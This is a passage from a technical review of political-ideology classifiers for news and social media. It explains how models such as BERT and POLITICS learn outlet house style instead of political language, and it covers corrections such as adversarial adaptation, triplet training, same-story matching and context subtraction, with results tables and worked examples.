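To test how much their classifiers relied on the outlet, Baly and colleagues set aside 1,200 test articles, 100 from each of 12 outlets, and trained each classifier in two ways. In the "random split", they added the 12 outlets' other 5,470 articles to the pool used for training and validation. In the "media-based split", they left those articles out, so the pool contained nothing from the test outlets.

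The test articles are the same in both cases, so the drop reflects transfer loss rather than harder articles. The media-based training set is somewhat smaller, at 22,969 articles instead of 26,828, but that can't explain much of a large drop.

The team tested BERT and an LSTM (long short-term memory network), an older and much smaller kind of neural network that reads text word by word. The last two rows of the table show the effect of two corrections explained below.

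| Training | LSTM accuracy | LSTM macro F1 | BERT accuracy | BERT macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always choosing the largest class | 41.7% | 0.20 | 41.7% | 0.20 |
| Test outlets included in training | 66.2% | 0.66 | 79.8% | 0.80 |
| Test outlets left out | 32.3% | 0.32 | 36.8% | 0.36 |
| Left out, with adversarial adaptation | 40.6% | 0.40 | 46.2% | 0.44 |
| Left out, with triplet training | 46.4% | 0.45 | 51.4% | 0.48 |

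Without a correction, BERT's accuracy fell from 79.8 to 36.8 per cent on outlets absent from its training data, which is close to random guessing and below the score from always choosing the largest class. Nearly everything it had learned was specific to the outlets it was trained on.

BERT lost 43 points and the LSTM lost 34, so the stronger model lost more. According to Baly and colleagues, Barrón-Cedeño and colleagues had found the same pattern in propaganda detection. In Verma's tests, a small variant of BERT beat the word-counting classifier on familiar subjects, but on new ones its average precision, a measure of ranking quality, fell by 12.9 points, compared with 5.2 for the word-counting classifier. A more capable model can learn a shortcut more thoroughly, and this can't be detected from its score on familiar data.

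On unseen outlets, BERT confused left with right in 27 per cent of articles. Baly and colleagues counted this confusion as an error of 2 and a confusion between neighbouring classes as an error of 1. BERT mislabelled 63 per cent of articles, so its average error would have been 0.63 if every mistake had been between neighbouring classes. It was 0.90, and the extra 0.27 comes from articles placed on the opposite side. This would happen if BERT gave articles from an unfamiliar outlet the label of a known outlet with a similar style.

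### Adversarial adaptation

One way to discourage the shortcut is to penalise the network for keeping information about the outlet. Baly and colleagues adapted a method from image recognition that divides the network into three parts. An encoder, here BERT or the LSTM, turns the article into a list of numbers. A label predictor uses the list to guess the ideology, and a media classifier uses the same list to guess the outlet. The total loss is

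L = Σ L_label − λ Σ L_media

where each term is large when that part of the network guesses badly, and λ sets how much weight the outlet gets. Baly and colleagues tried values of λ from 0 to 1 and got the best results with 0.7.

The minus sign means that the loss falls as the media classifier's error rises. But the media classifier must still be trained to identify the outlet, because otherwise the loss could fall just because it guesses badly, while the house style remains in the encoding. A technique called gradient reversal solves this. Training works backwards through the network, calculating how each weight should change to reduce the error. The media classifier's weights change in the direction that helps it recognise outlets. A reversal layer then flips the sign of the signal before it reaches the encoder, so the encoder's weights change in the direction that makes outlets harder to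 recognise.

In an invented example, the label loss is 0.5, the media loss is 2.0 and λ is 0.7, so the total is 0.5 − 0.7 × 2.0 = −0.9. If the encoder stops representing some feature of house style, the label loss might rise to 0.8 and the media loss to 3.0, making the total 0.8 − 0.7 × 3.0 = −1.3. This total is lower, so training removes the feature, even though ideology predictions on the training articles get worse.

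The method raised BERT's accuracy on unseen outlets from 36.8 to 46.2 per cent. It cannot work perfectly when nearly all of an outlet's articles share one ideology. Knowing that an article leans right then rules out the left-leaning outlets, so an encoder that removed all information about the outlet would also have to remove information about ideology.

### Triplet training

The second correction worked better. Before the usual training, Baly and colleagues trained the encoder on groups of three articles about the same topic. The first is the anchor a. The positive example p has the same ideology as the anchor but comes from another outlet, while the negative example n has a different ideology and comes from the anchor's own outlet. The loss for each triplet is

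max(D(a, p) − D(a, n) + ε, 0)

where D is the distance between two articles' encodings and ε is a margin. The loss is zero only if the anchor is closer to the positive example than to the negative one by at least the margin.

Suppose the margin is 1 and the encoder has learned house style. The two articles from the same outlet are close together, with D(a, n) = 0.5, and the two that share an ideology are far apart, with D(a, p) = 1.4. The loss is 1.4 − 0.5 + 1 = 1.9. Later in training, the distances might be D(a, p) = 0.8 and D(a, n) = 1.1. The order is now right, but the gap is smaller than the margin, so a loss of 0.7 remains. At 0.4 and 1.6, the sum is −0.2, so the loss is zero and this triplet no longer changes the encoder. House style can't lower the loss, because in every triplet it pulls together the two articles that should be far apart.

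Triplet training raised BERT's accuracy on unseen outlets to 51.4 per cent. Its average error fell to 0.51, which implies that it now placed only 2 or 3 per cent of articles on the opposite political side. Some of that improvement may come from BERT choosing "centre" more often. The 0.51 may also be unreliable, because the paper reports an average error of 0.32 for a model that mislabelled half the articles, which is impossible.

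Each of these triplets must include at least one of the 1,080 articles whose label differs from their outlet's, because the anchor and the negative example share an outlet but not a label. Baly and colleagues sampled 35,017 triplets, so each of these articles must have appeared in more than 30 on average. A dataset labelled purely by outlet would contain no such articles and so could not supply these triplets. Later work instead matches left and right coverage of the same story.

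### Adding information about the outlet

Baly and colleagues also tried giving the classifier a description of the outlet, taken from either its Wikipedia page or the bios of up to 1,000 of its Twitter followers. They joined the encoded description to the encoded article just before the final layer. All the results below are for outlets left out of training.

| Input | LSTM accuracy | LSTM macro F1 | BERT accuracy | BERT macro F1 |
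|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia page only | 41.9% | 0.41 | 41.9% | 0.41 |
| Wikipedia page and article | 40.8% | 0.40 | 41.9% | 0.42 |
| Wikipedia page and article, with triplet training | 46.5% | 0.48 | 49.8% | 0.51 |
| Followers' bios only | 62.7% | 0.60 | 62.7% | 0.60 |
| Followers' bios and article | 62.7% | 0.60 | 63.1% | 0.60 |
| Followers' bios and article, with triplet training | 70.0% | 0.62 | 72.0% | 0.64 |

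A classifier that used only the bios of an outlet's followers reached 62.7 per cent accuracy, 11 points more than the best classifier that used the articles' text. It gave every article from the same outlet the same label. Adding the articles' text to the bios made almost no difference without triplet training, but raised BERT's accuracy by another 9 points after it.

The labels favour this result because 97 per cent of articles share their outlet's label, which makes a good description of the outlet nearly as useful as the label itself. BERT also seems to have missed political content that people can see, which would help explain its low score from text alone. The two researchers who labelled news excerpts for Wang and colleagues matched the outlet's label 82 and 90 per cent of the time. They worked on a newer collection, but their scores were much higher than BERT's.

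### Repeating the test with other outlets

Baly and colleagues trained each model only once and tested it on 12 outlets, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain. Later studies used their released files, which differ considerably from the dataset described in the paper. Kamal, Hartford and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Unbiased News Article Representations*, counted 37,554 articles from 389 outlets in the released files. With a random split, their BERT-based classifier was 74.9 per cent accurate. When they held out a random 7 per cent of the outlets, accuracy fell to 51.6 per cent, a drop of 23 points, compared with 43 for Baly and colleagues.

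Adding the outlet's Wikipedia page brought Kamal and colleagues' result back up to 68.5 per cent, although it had hardly improved Baly and colleagues' result. Kamal and colleagues present this as reducing the model's bias towards familiar outlets. But a Wikipedia page may state that an outlet is conservative or liberal, which would let the classifier predict the outlet's label without any better analysis of the article.

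Hong, Cho and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Structure and Style*, showed how much a classifier's score depends on which outlets are in the test. They built two test sets, each with four left, four centre and four right outlets, and trained BERT 20 times. Its average macro F1 was 0.42 on one set and 0.51 on the other. The standard deviation between training runs was about 0.01, so the difference comes from the outlets. With other outlets, Baly and colleagues might well have found a score several points higher or lower.

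Training on more articles from the same outlets helped only a little. When Hong and colleagues increased the training set from 1,000 to 21,900 articles, BERT's F1 rose by about 0.05 on each test set. Their own model encodes each sentence separately and learns which sentences carry the main point and which support it. It reached F1 scores of 0.48 and 0.52 on the two test sets, a clear gain on the harder one but a small gain on the other.

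More recent tests have used language models without training them on labelled articles. In 2026, Wang and colleagues reported that GPT-4o correctly labelled 62 per cent of the articles from Baly and colleagues' dataset using only their text. This is better than BERT managed on unseen outlets, but GPT-4o may have already encountered any of these outlets in its training data. *LLMs left, right, and center* (Hernandes, 2024) found GPT-4 useful for rating news sites from their web addresses alone, so it must have learned about many of them in training. GPT-4o's accuracy also rose to 68 per cent when the prompt listed well-known outlets and their leanings. Wang and colleagues write that they never told the model which outlet an article came from, so it may have recognised some outlets from the text.

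A classifier that is given the outlet's name can label an item by its outlet instead of its content. In *Whose Side Are You On?*, a 2025 study of ideology in news and online video, a language model labelled the ideology of YouTube videos from their titles. When the input also included the name of the news channel, the model changed its labels for non-political videos to match the channel's ideology.

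A classifier that sorts news by subject can remain fairly accurate on new outlets. *FrenchNews-7* (2026) reports that CamemBERT, a French relative of BERT, sorted articles from four unseen French outlets into seven subjects with 79.9 per cent accuracy. People who labelled a sample without seeing the outlet agreed with the publisher's category 82.6 per cent of the time, so there was little room for improvement. Subject is easier to recognise than ideology, but the training data also differs. In ideology datasets, a classifier can infer the label from the outlet, which is much harder to do for subject because most outlets cover sport, politics and the economy.

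### Labels by publisher and labels by hand

If classifiers do poorly on new outlets because their training labels coincide with outlets, labels based on reading each article should help. *SemEval-2019 Task 4* (Kiesel, Mestre and colleagues, 2019) describes a competition on detecting extremely partisan ("hyperpartisan") news that provided some articles labeled by outlet and others labeled individually.

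For the larger dataset, the organisers collected 754,000 articles from 383 publishers and labelled them using two published lists of partisan outlets. For the smaller one, three people rated each article on a five-point scale, and the organisers kept the 1,273 articles on which the raters agreed sufficiently. Teams could train on 645 of these, and the other 628 formed the main test set. No publisher appeared in both the training and test data, so every result is for unseen outlets.

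The best of the 42 teams was 82.2 per cent accurate on the hand-labelled test, where guessing would score 50. It had trained only on the hand-labelled articles, after finding no way to benefit from the publisher-labelled ones. The second-placed team, at 82.0 per cent, also used only hand-labelled articles. The third used the publisher-labelled articles only to pick out telling phrases. Five teams trained their models only on publisher-labelled articles. They had up to a thousand times as much training data, but with poorer labels, and scored between 57.8 and 72.9 per cent.

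It also did not produce high scores on new publishers when the test labels came from the same lists. The best accuracy on a separate test set labelled by publisher was 70.6 per cent, and the team that achieved it ranked 27th on the hand-labelled articles, with 65.6 per cent.

Kiesel and colleagues suggest that publisher labels are wrong for the articles a classifier would learn most from, such as a balanced report on a partisan site. Those articles would help it separate partisan language from the publisher's style, much as the 1,080 exceptions do in triplet training. The publisher-labelled articles still had some use as plain text. *Harvey Mudd College at SemEval-2019 Task 4* (2019) describes a system that trained BERT first on them and then on the hand-labelled articles, and came tenth with 77.1 per cent. *Embedding-Based Approaches to Hyperpartisan News Detection* (2025) left them out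 because their labels were too noisy.

The 82 per cent result shows that a classifier can work on unfamiliar outlets after training on a few hundred examples, if the labels describe the articles themselves. Hand labels may not solve the problem for left, centre and right, however. Extreme one-sidedness is probably easier to spot than an ordinary political leaning, and the competition did not test whether classifiers could identify which side an article was on.

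### What remains when the text is a tweet

An ordinary person's tweet has no house style, so a classifier that relies on house style loses that cue. Its score on unseen outlets is therefore a better starting point for predicting its accuracy on tweets than its cross-validation score. For BERT in the study by Baly and colleagues, that starting point is 37 to 51 per cent instead of 80. Most of the drop that a researcher sees when moving from news to tweets could already occur on unseen news outlets, but a test set from familiar outlets would hide it.

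Tweets are likely to be even harder to classify than articles from an unseen outlet, because they are not news articles at all. The shortcut may also produce systematic errors. If the right-leaning sites in the training data wrote more informally than the left-leaning ones, a classifier could label casual tweets "right" whatever they were about.

House style may also explain why some classifiers work well on short excerpts from news articles. The Harvey Mudd team found that its classifier needed only about 100 word pieces and gave consistent answers throughout an article. Volf and Simko likewise found no loss of accuracy when they discarded most of each long article. These results could arise because political language appears throughout a partisan article, or because house style does, which would not help a classifier on tweets. When Wang and colleagues gave GPT-4o short summaries or first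 paragraphs, averaging 77 words, it was 45 per cent accurate, compared with 62 per cent on full articles. The short texts came from a different collection, so length may not be the only cause.

Verma trained three models on news articles from the Reuters collection and tested them on brief political claims that fact-checkers had rated, although the models predicted truth and not ideology. All three had near-perfect scores on the Reuters collection, but their AUC on the claims was between 0.54 and 0.57, barely above chance.

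Adversarial and triplet training remove differences between outlets, but they don't by themselves prepare a classifier for tweets, because the encoder can still rely on anything that all news articles share, such as a headline followed by several paragraphs of explanation. The original form of adversarial adaptation might help more, because it needs labels in only one domain. A researcher could train the label predictor on news articles and replace the media classifier with one trained to distinguish articles from unlabelled tweets. The encoder would then learn to represent the two alike. This could reduce covariate shift, but if the news labels still coincided with outlets, the label predictor could still use any remaining traces of house style.

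## Training on coverage of the same story by left and right outlets

A classifier trained on news can learn to predict an article's label from its subject as well as from house style, because left-leaning and right-leaning outlets choose different subjects. Suppose right-leaning outlets published 70 of the 100 articles about border security in a training set. A classifier that labelled every such article "right" would be correct 70 per cent of the time without learning how either side writes about the border. It would also label a left-wing user's tweet about the border "right".

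Same-story data, which groups left, centre or right coverage of one event, removes this shortcut. If every group has as many left articles as right ones, P(right | story) is the same for every story, so knowing the subject does not help predict the label. The classifier has to use differences in wording, emphasis and choice of facts within each group.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *POLITICS*, give the example of coverage of Donald Trump's positive COVID-19 test. The left-leaning Daily Kos wrote that Trump had lied about when he received the result. The right-leaning *Washington Times* and Breitbart reported that he felt well and had thanked Americans for their support. The word "lied" signals slant, but the two right-leaning excerpts contain no such word and are slanted through their choice of facts.

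Other studies also found slant in the selection of facts. *All Things Considered* (2023) describes a model that compares articles on the same story and labels each event by whether it appears in one, some or all of them. The model predicted ideology less well after the researchers removed the events that one side had favoured. *It's All Relative* (2023) ranked the articles on each story by how biased their language was. The *Washington Examiner*, which AllSides rates as leaning right, scored low. The researchers read its articles and found that it gave more space to certain views but did not use slanted words. A tweet of 18 words is too short to show much of this kind of slant.

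A classifier trained on articles matched by story can still use the source shortcut by recognising an outlet's style. It may rely on style more than before, because it can no longer use the subject.

### Where the matched articles come from

Most same-story datasets come from AllSides, whose editors present left, centre and right coverage of major stories side by side. *Balancing Engagement and Polarization* (2025) used the opening paragraphs of articles on 9,982 events from June 2012 to October 2024. On average, ChatGPT scored left outlets' articles further left than centre outlets' articles on the same events, and right outlets' articles further right, so some slant is still detectable when the story is the same.

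*Qbias* (2023) describes a public collection of 21,747 articles from the same AllSides pages. Only 4,252 are from the centre, so if each story has one article per side, at most 4,252 stories have left, centre and right versions, and these account for no more than 59 per cent of the articles. According to Volf and Simko, the texts average only 66 words, much closer in length to a tweet than to the full articles in most news datasets.

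The Webis research group published two datasets that also use AllSides labels. It built the first, Webis bias flipper 18, for programs that rewrite a headline with the opposite slant, and later published Webis news bias 20. Volf and Simko compared titles and short passages across datasets and found that the two Webis sets share 5,132 texts, or 80 per cent of the first and 66 per cent of the second. About 42 per cent of the first and 50 per cent of the second also occur in the dataset of Baly and colleagues. A researcher who trained a classifier on one of these datasets and tested it on another could therefore be testing it largely on its own training articles.

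BASIL is much smaller but has better labels. *In Plain Sight* (2019) describes BASIL's 100 groups of three articles, one each from the *New York Times*, Fox News and HuffPost. Annotators picked 16 of the stories, and a program matched the rest by comparing headlines and opening sentences of articles published within three days of each other. The annotators then marked bias in the text without knowing which outlet had published it. BASIL has no centre outlet, so *Mitigating Media Bias through Neutral Article Generation* (2021) replaced the *New York Times* articles with coverage of the same events by outlets such as Reuters and the BBC.

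*When Bigger Isn't Better* (Huang, Maab and Yamagishi, 2026) introduces FairNews, a dataset for testing whether language models summarise the news fairly. A program grouped the articles by event, and the researchers checked the groups and kept only events that all three sides had covered.

| Dataset | Size | Left / centre / right | Source of the matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qbias | 21,747 articles | 47 / 20 / 33% | AllSides |
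| Webis bias flipper 18 | 6,400 articles | 37 / 24 / 39% | AllSides |
| Webis news bias 20 | 7,722 articles | 47 / 16 / 37% | AllSides |
| BASIL | 300 articles on 100 stories | Two left outlets, one right | Annotators and a program |
| FairNews | 742 articles on 181 events | All three in every event | A program, with manual checks |
| BIGNEWS, matched version | 1,060,512 groups, 4.29 articles each on average | About equal before matching | A program |

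When a story has more articles from one side than the other, a classifier can still use the subject to predict ideology. In FairNews, events with six or more articles have more coverage from the left than from the centre or right. If an event had four left articles and one right, a classifier that recognised the event and always answered "left" would be correct for 80 per cent of its articles. Sampling one article per side from each story avoids this, but discards data.

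### How POLITICS matches articles

Liu and colleagues needed far more articles than AllSides offers, because they wanted to train a general model of political language before fine-tuning it for particular tasks. Their collection, BIGNEWS, contains 3,689,229 articles about US politics published between 2000 and 2021 by 11 outlets: five on the left, three in the centre and three on the right. They reduced it to about 2.33 million articles so that each side contributed equally, and wrote a program to find articles on the same story.

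The program takes each article in turn and compares it with articles that other outlets published up to three days before or after. The similarity of two articles is

sim = 0.4 × sim_text + 0.6 × sim_entities

Here sim_text is the cosine similarity of the two articles' TF-IDF vectors, which is 0 if they share no words and 1 if they use the same words in the same proportions. sim_entities measures the overlap between the names they mention, including people, places and organisations. Both use only each article's title and first five sentences. The program keeps the most similar article from each outlet if that article scores at least 0.23 and shares at least one name with the first article near the beginning.

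The following invented example shows the calculation, using the number of mentions as the weight of each name. Article A mentions "Trump" three times and "Walter", "Reed", "White" and "House" once each, since the program splits names into words. Article B mentions "Trump" twice and "Walter", "Reed" and "Biden" once each. For each word, take the smaller of the two counts and add them up, which gives 2 + 1 + 1 = 4. The larger counts add up to 3 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 8. The entity overlap is 4/8 = 0.5. If the text similarity is 0.20, the score is

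0.4 × 0.20 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.38

which is above 0.23, so the articles match. Article C, about a tax bill, mentions "Trump" and "Congress" twice each and "Senate" once. Its overlap with A is 2/10 = 0.2. With a text similarity of 0.05, it scores 0.02 + 0.12 = 0.14 and does not match.

An entity overlap of 0.39 passes the threshold even if the text similarity is close to zero, so the program can match two different stories that involve the same people in the same week. It can also miss a true match if the two sides mention different people in their opening sentences, and that choice of people is itself a form of slant.

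Liu and colleagues tested the program on stories that people had matched. They report the mean reciprocal rank, in which each article scores 1 if the program ranks a correct match first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on, and the scores are averaged. The result was 0.612 on BASIL, which they had also used to choose the weights and the threshold, and 0.679 on 1,316 AllSides stories. A score of 0.679 means that a correct match came first for between 36 and 68 per cent of the articles. This probably understates the program's accuracy, because the program searched all of BIGNEWS, and an article on the same story outside the test set would have counted as an error.

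The matched version has 1,060,512 groups, averaging 4.29 articles each. That adds up to about 4.5 million articles, nearly twice as many as the collection contains, so some articles must appear in more than one group. The program builds a group around each article, so several outlets' articles on one story produce similar groups. There are therefore fewer separate stories than groups.

### What the model learns from a matched group

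Liu and colleagues started from RoBERTa and continued its training with three objectives.

The ideology objective uses a triplet loss like that of Baly and colleagues. The anchor is an article from a left or right outlet. The positive and negative examples are articles on the same story, the positive from another outlet on the same side and the negative from an outlet on the opposite side. Baly and colleagues matched articles only by topic. Liu and colleagues object that matching on a topic such as "Asia" can pair an article on Japan's economy with one on Indian troops.

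The **story objective** uses the same anchor and positive example, but the negative example is an article from the anchor's outlet about a different story. A model that grouped articles only by house style would therefore have a high loss.

The **masking objective** trains the model to fill in missing words, as BERT's developers also did. Normally the program hides 15 per cent of the words at random. Here it gives each name or sentiment word a 30 per cent chance of being hidden, then hides other words until 15 per cent of the text is missing. The model therefore gets more practice at predicting whom an article mentions and how it describes them.

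The total loss gives the masking objective half the weight and the other two a quarter each:

L = 0.25 L_ideology + 0.25 L_story + 0.5 L_masking

Liu and colleagues present the story objective as a way to stop the model from relying on an outlet's language, but it only makes such reliance harder. Suppose the model records only whether an article comes from a left or a right outlet, and places the two sides 1 unit apart. The ideology objective has a margin of 0.5, so its loss is max(0 − 1 + 0.5, 0) = 0. The story objective has a margin of 1, and the anchor is at distance 0 from both other articles, so its loss is max(0 − 0 + 1, 0) = 1. The model can remove this loss by also recording the subject, so that different stories are at least 1 unit apart. Both losses are then zero, but the model still identifies the side by the outlet's style.

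The triplets of Baly and colleagues ruled this out because the anchor and the negative example came from the same outlet but had different labels. BIGNEWS can't supply such triplets, since all articles from an outlet have the same label. Liu and colleagues removed outlets' names, as well as opening or closing paragraphs containing sentences that an outlet had used more than 100 times, but this leaves most of an outlet's style intact.

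### Results on tweets, comments, speeches and news

Liu and colleagues tested the finished model, POLITICS, on 11 tasks. Six involve predicting the ideology of a text or its author, and the other five involve predicting stance, meaning whether a text is for or against a given person, organisation or idea. The table gives each model's macro F1, averaged over five runs. The word-counting classifier is a support vector machine.

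| Kind of text | Task | Word counting | RoBERTa | POLITICS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets | Ideology of a user, from all their tweets | 0.429 | 0.489 | 0.489 |
| Tweets | Stance on a subject covered in training | 0.512 | 0.702 | 0.694 |
| Tweets | Stance on a new subject | 0.329 | 0.631 | 0.613 |
| Comments | Ideology, from one YouTube comment | 0.653 | 0.667 | 0.678 |
| Comments | Ideology of a YouTube user, from all their comments | 0.665 | 0.680 | 0.787 |
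| Comments | Stance in an online debate | 0.395 | 0.763 | 0.767 |
| Speeches | Party of a speaker in Congress | 0.713 | 0.673 | 0.709 |
| News | Extremely left, extremely right or neither | 0.613 | 0.604 | 0.703 |
| News | Rating of the outlet, on five levels | 0.525 | 0.748 | 0.749 |
| News | Stance of a sentence | 0.511 | 0.682 | 0.734 |
| News | Stance of an article | 0.308 | 0.414 | 0.519 |

POLITICS scored 0.677 on average and RoBERTa 0.641. The gain averaged 0.06 on the four news tasks, 0.04 on the three kinds of comments and 0.04 on speeches, where counting words still did slightly better than POLITICS. On tweets, POLITICS equaled RoBERTa at predicting users' ideology and was slightly worse at both stance tasks.

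Liu and colleagues report that POLITICS improves most on long and formal texts, which they attribute to its training on news. But length does not explain the result for Twitter users, whose combined tweets averaged 2,298 words, more than any other text in the table. POLITICS gained 0.11 on the combined YouTube comments, although they averaged 1,213 words and about the same number of users were available for training as on Twitter.

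A more likely explanation is that the YouTube users were arguing with political opponents, whereas many of the Twitter users, who came from a survey by Preoţiuc-Pietro and colleagues, rarely mentioned politics. A better model of political language helps little with tweets that contain hardly any of it. The Twitter labels may also have been out of date, because Liu and colleagues collected new tweets but assumed that the users' views had not changed since the survey.

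Before each test, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned POLITICS on labelled examples from the same dataset, such as 7,000 speeches or 1,079 Twitter users. These scores therefore measure how well the model adapts to a new domain when labels are available, not how well it transfers directly. Liu and colleagues write that its ability to work across genres needs further evaluation. A researcher with no labelled tweets can't assume that a classifier trained on BIGNEWS would reach even 0.489. POLITICS can be useful when there are a few labels, since on average it did better than RoBERTa on the ideology tasks even when both were fine-tuned on only 16 examples.

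Some of the gain on news may also come from recognising outlets. Liu and colleagues built the task with extreme articles from the hand-labelled articles in the 2019 competition, using each outlet's rating to divide the extreme ones into left and right. They split the articles at random, so one outlet could appear in both training and testing. On this task, POLITICS scored 0.10 higher than RoBERTa. On the competition's original two-way task, which does not distinguish left from right, POLITICS was 85.2 per cent accurate and RoBERTa 84.3 per cent. The tasks differ in other ways too, but the large gain appeared only where the labels depended partly on the outlet.

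### Which parts of the training helped

Liu and colleagues repeated the tests after removing one part of the training at a time. The table shows how macro F1 changed.

| Change to the training | Six ideology tasks | Five stance tasks | Twitter users' ideology |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ideology objective | −0.069 | −0.044 | −0.034 |
| No story objective | +0.002 | −0.027 | −0.018 |
| No extra masking of names | −0.002 | −0.011 | −0.012 |
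| No extra masking of sentiment words | −0.004 | −0.006 | −0.014 |
| Predicting the outlet's side directly, without triplets | +0.007 | −0.014 | −0.040 |

The ideology objective mattered most. Without it, the score on extreme news articles fell by 0.16 and the score on YouTube users by 0.13. The story objective helped with stance but not, on average, with ideology.

In the last row, the model learned to predict the outlet's side without comparing articles. This raised the score for predicting outlet ratings by 0.047 and lowered the score for Twitter users by 0.040, as one would expect if the model had learned more about outlets and less about political language. But it also slightly raised the scores for YouTube comments and speeches, and results for Twitter users varied by about 0.02 between runs, so the evidence for this explanation is weak.

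These tests don't show whether the articles need to be about the same story. Liu and colleagues also trained a model on BIGNEWS with triplets matched by topic, as Baly and colleagues had done.

| Continued training on BIGNEWS | Six ideology tasks | Five stance tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None (RoBERTa) | 0.643 | 0.638 |
| Ordinary masking only | 0.646 | 0.632 |
| Triplets matched by topic | 0.681 | 0.586 |
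| Triplets matched by story | 0.673 | 0.641 |
| Triplets matched by story, with masking (POLITICS) | 0.686 | 0.666 |

Training on more news barely improved ideology prediction, while training on comparisons between articles from different sides clearly improved it. For ideology, triplets matched by topic worked about as well as triplets matched by story, so most of the benefit seems to come from comparing left and right. Matching by story helped only with stance, perhaps because judging an author's attitude to a person requires attention to what the text says about that person.

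### Subtracting the subject inside the model

Matching articles is one way to separate what a text is about from the position it takes. Another is to build the separation into the model, which does not require two texts on the same story. Chen, Walker and Saligrama (2023), in *Filtering Context Mitigates Scarcity and Selection Bias in Political Ideology Prediction*, represent each text as a list of numbers x and split it into three parts:

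x = c + f + ε

The context c represents the subject and should be politically neutral. The position f represents the author's view of that subject, and ε is whatever c and f do not capture.

In an invented example, a model represents each text with two numbers. A conservative speech about guns is (3.0, 0.4), a liberal speech about guns is (3.0, −0.4), and a conservative speech about health care is (−2.0, 0.5). The two conservative speeches are 5.0 units apart, while the two speeches about guns are 0.8 apart. If the model subtracts the context for each topic, (3.0, 0) for guns and (−2.0, 0) for health care, the speeches become (0, 0.4), (0, −0.4) and (0, 0.5). The two conservative speeches are now 0.1 apart, and the liberal speech is at least 0.8 from both.

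The model has to learn the contexts, because nobody labels them. It does so as follows:

1. Represent each text by the average of its word vectors. These come from GloVe, an older method that gives each word one fixed list of numbers.
2. For each theme, average the vectors of some neutral words, such as "guns" or "taxes", to get a starting point for its context. A text's context is a mixture of these themes.
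3. Use a neural network to compress the text into a short ideology vector z, and compute the position f from z.
4. Train the network so that c + f comes close to the original x, using texts with and without labels. On the labelled texts, also train it to predict the label from z alone.

The model also assumes that ideology vectors cluster around two centres, as one would expect in a two-party system.

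Chen, Walker and Saligrama tested the method on about 220,000 congressional speeches from 2009 to 2020. To imitate the bias towards committed partisans in social media labels, they hid the labels of the least extreme members. The table shows accuracy at predicting the speaker's party when only the given share of speeches had labels.

| Speeches with labels | Simple network on word vectors | RoBERTa | Model without the context part | Full model |
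|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 84.5% | 83.6% | 78.3% | 81.3% |
| 20% | 87.9% | 78.1% | 82.0% | 83.3% |
| 5% | 61.1% | 49.5% | 77.5% | 84.0% |
| 1% | 50.7% | 50.9% | 65.7% | 68.6% |

The full model was slightly worse than the simple network when labels were plentiful, but 23 points better when 5 per cent of speeches were labelled. Separating out the context accounts for 6.5 of those points, the difference between the last two columns. The rest must come from other parts of the design, such as learning from unlabelled speeches.

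RoBERTa's results in the study by Chen, Walker and Saligrama look too low to be a fair comparison. With about 10,000 randomly chosen labels, it was 51.6 per cent accurate, about the same as chance. Liu and colleagues got a macro F1 of 0.67 from it on congressional speeches with 7,000 labels. The two studies used different speeches and added different layers to RoBERTa, but a gap this large suggests that its training failed in the first study.

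In a second test, which is closer to a change of domain, the researchers trained the models on speeches about eight themes, including abortion, the economy and sport, and tested them on 60 others. Subtracting the context raised the full model's accuracy on the new themes from 81.6 to 86.1 per cent, compared with 78.8 for the simple network and 58.2 for RoBERTa. The researchers describe separating the themes but not the speakers, so the models may have identified some members by their habits of speech.

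Chen, Walker and Saligrama tested whether the contexts were neutral by asking crowd workers to rate words close to those contexts from −1 (liberal) to 1 (conservative). The average rating was 0.06, compared with −0.34 for words from liberal media and 0.32 for words from conservative media.

The researchers also used 60,000 posts from an online forum about gun control, whose users had stated their own ideology. These posts were their closest data to social media, and all were about one political subject. The table shows accuracy on users whose labels the model had not seen. The labels again came from the most extreme users. The table compares the model with a neural network that labels more texts itself and then trains on them.

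| Posts with labels | Slight leanings: comparison | Slight leanings: full model | Extreme views: comparison | Extreme views: full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 69.3% | 83.1% | 98.6% | 99.2% |
| 20% | 59.4% | 65.9% | 81.2% | 94.5% |
| 5% | 50.4% | 56.5% | 70.6% | 81.9% |

The full model did better in every case, but with few labels it did little better than chance on people with slight leanings. The researchers did not test the method on Twitter, though they suggest that as a possible next step.

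### What matching leaves out

Most same-story datasets still take their labels from outlets. Haider et al. (2026) point out that outlet ratings overlook how an outlet's slant varies between topics and events. This matters more when articles are matched, because the comparison depends on the left and right articles differing. *It's All Relative* notes that partisan outlets often reprint reports from agencies such as Reuters and the Associated Press word for word. A left and a right outlet can therefore publish the same text with opposite labels. Liu and colleagues removed near-identical articles from each group, but versions that editors had shortened or partly rewritten could remain.

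Matching also discards evidence, because an outlet's choice of stories is itself a sign of its politics. Volf and Simko mention that the news aggregator Ground News uses the term "blindspots" for political stories that one side covers far more than the other. Huang and colleagues dropped every event that any of the three sides had ignored, so their training data excludes stories that only one side considered worth reporting. This removes useful evidence if conservatives on Twitter share the interests of conservative outlets, but if they mostly tweet about the same events as everyone else, a classifier that relies on a story's subject will mislabel them.

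The method used to match articles would rarely work for tweets. A tweet that mentions "Trump" once and is plainly about the same event as article A in the earlier example would have an entity overlap of 0.14, because the smaller counts add up to 1 and the larger ones to 7. Even with a text similarity of 0.20, its score would be 0.4 × 0.20 + 0.6 × 0.14 = 0.17, below the threshold of 0.23. Tweets that link to the same article or reply to the same post would be easier to group, but someone would still have to find out which side their authors were on. Most tweets by ordinary users are not about a news event and have no counterpart from the other side.

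A tweet might not need its own counterpart if the classifier already had a summary of how each side had discussed the event. Nakshatri, Mehta and colleagues (2025) tried this with news articles in *Talking Point based Ideological Discourse Analysis in News Events*. They used 6,141 articles from 126 outlets on 24 events, such as the passage of a COVID-19 relief bill, and had ChatGPT summarise what the left and the right typically said about each event. They then gave ChatGPT new articles on the same events and asked which summaries each article fitted better, without revealing which side the summaries came from. The F1 score was 0.766, compared with 0.735 when they asked only for the article's ideology. It rose to 0.797 when they added details of whom each side had praised or blamed. Tweets about those events could be compared with the same summaries, although the new articles were much longer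 than tweets and, like the articles summarised, came from news outlets.

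## Mixing twelve datasets from different kinds of text

Matching articles by story removes one shortcut, but the classifier is still trained only on news. The other main remedy is to train on several kinds of text at once. A feature that predicts the label only in news articles, such as house style, should get less weight than one that also predicts it in tweets and party platforms. Volf and Simko tested this idea with twelve datasets.

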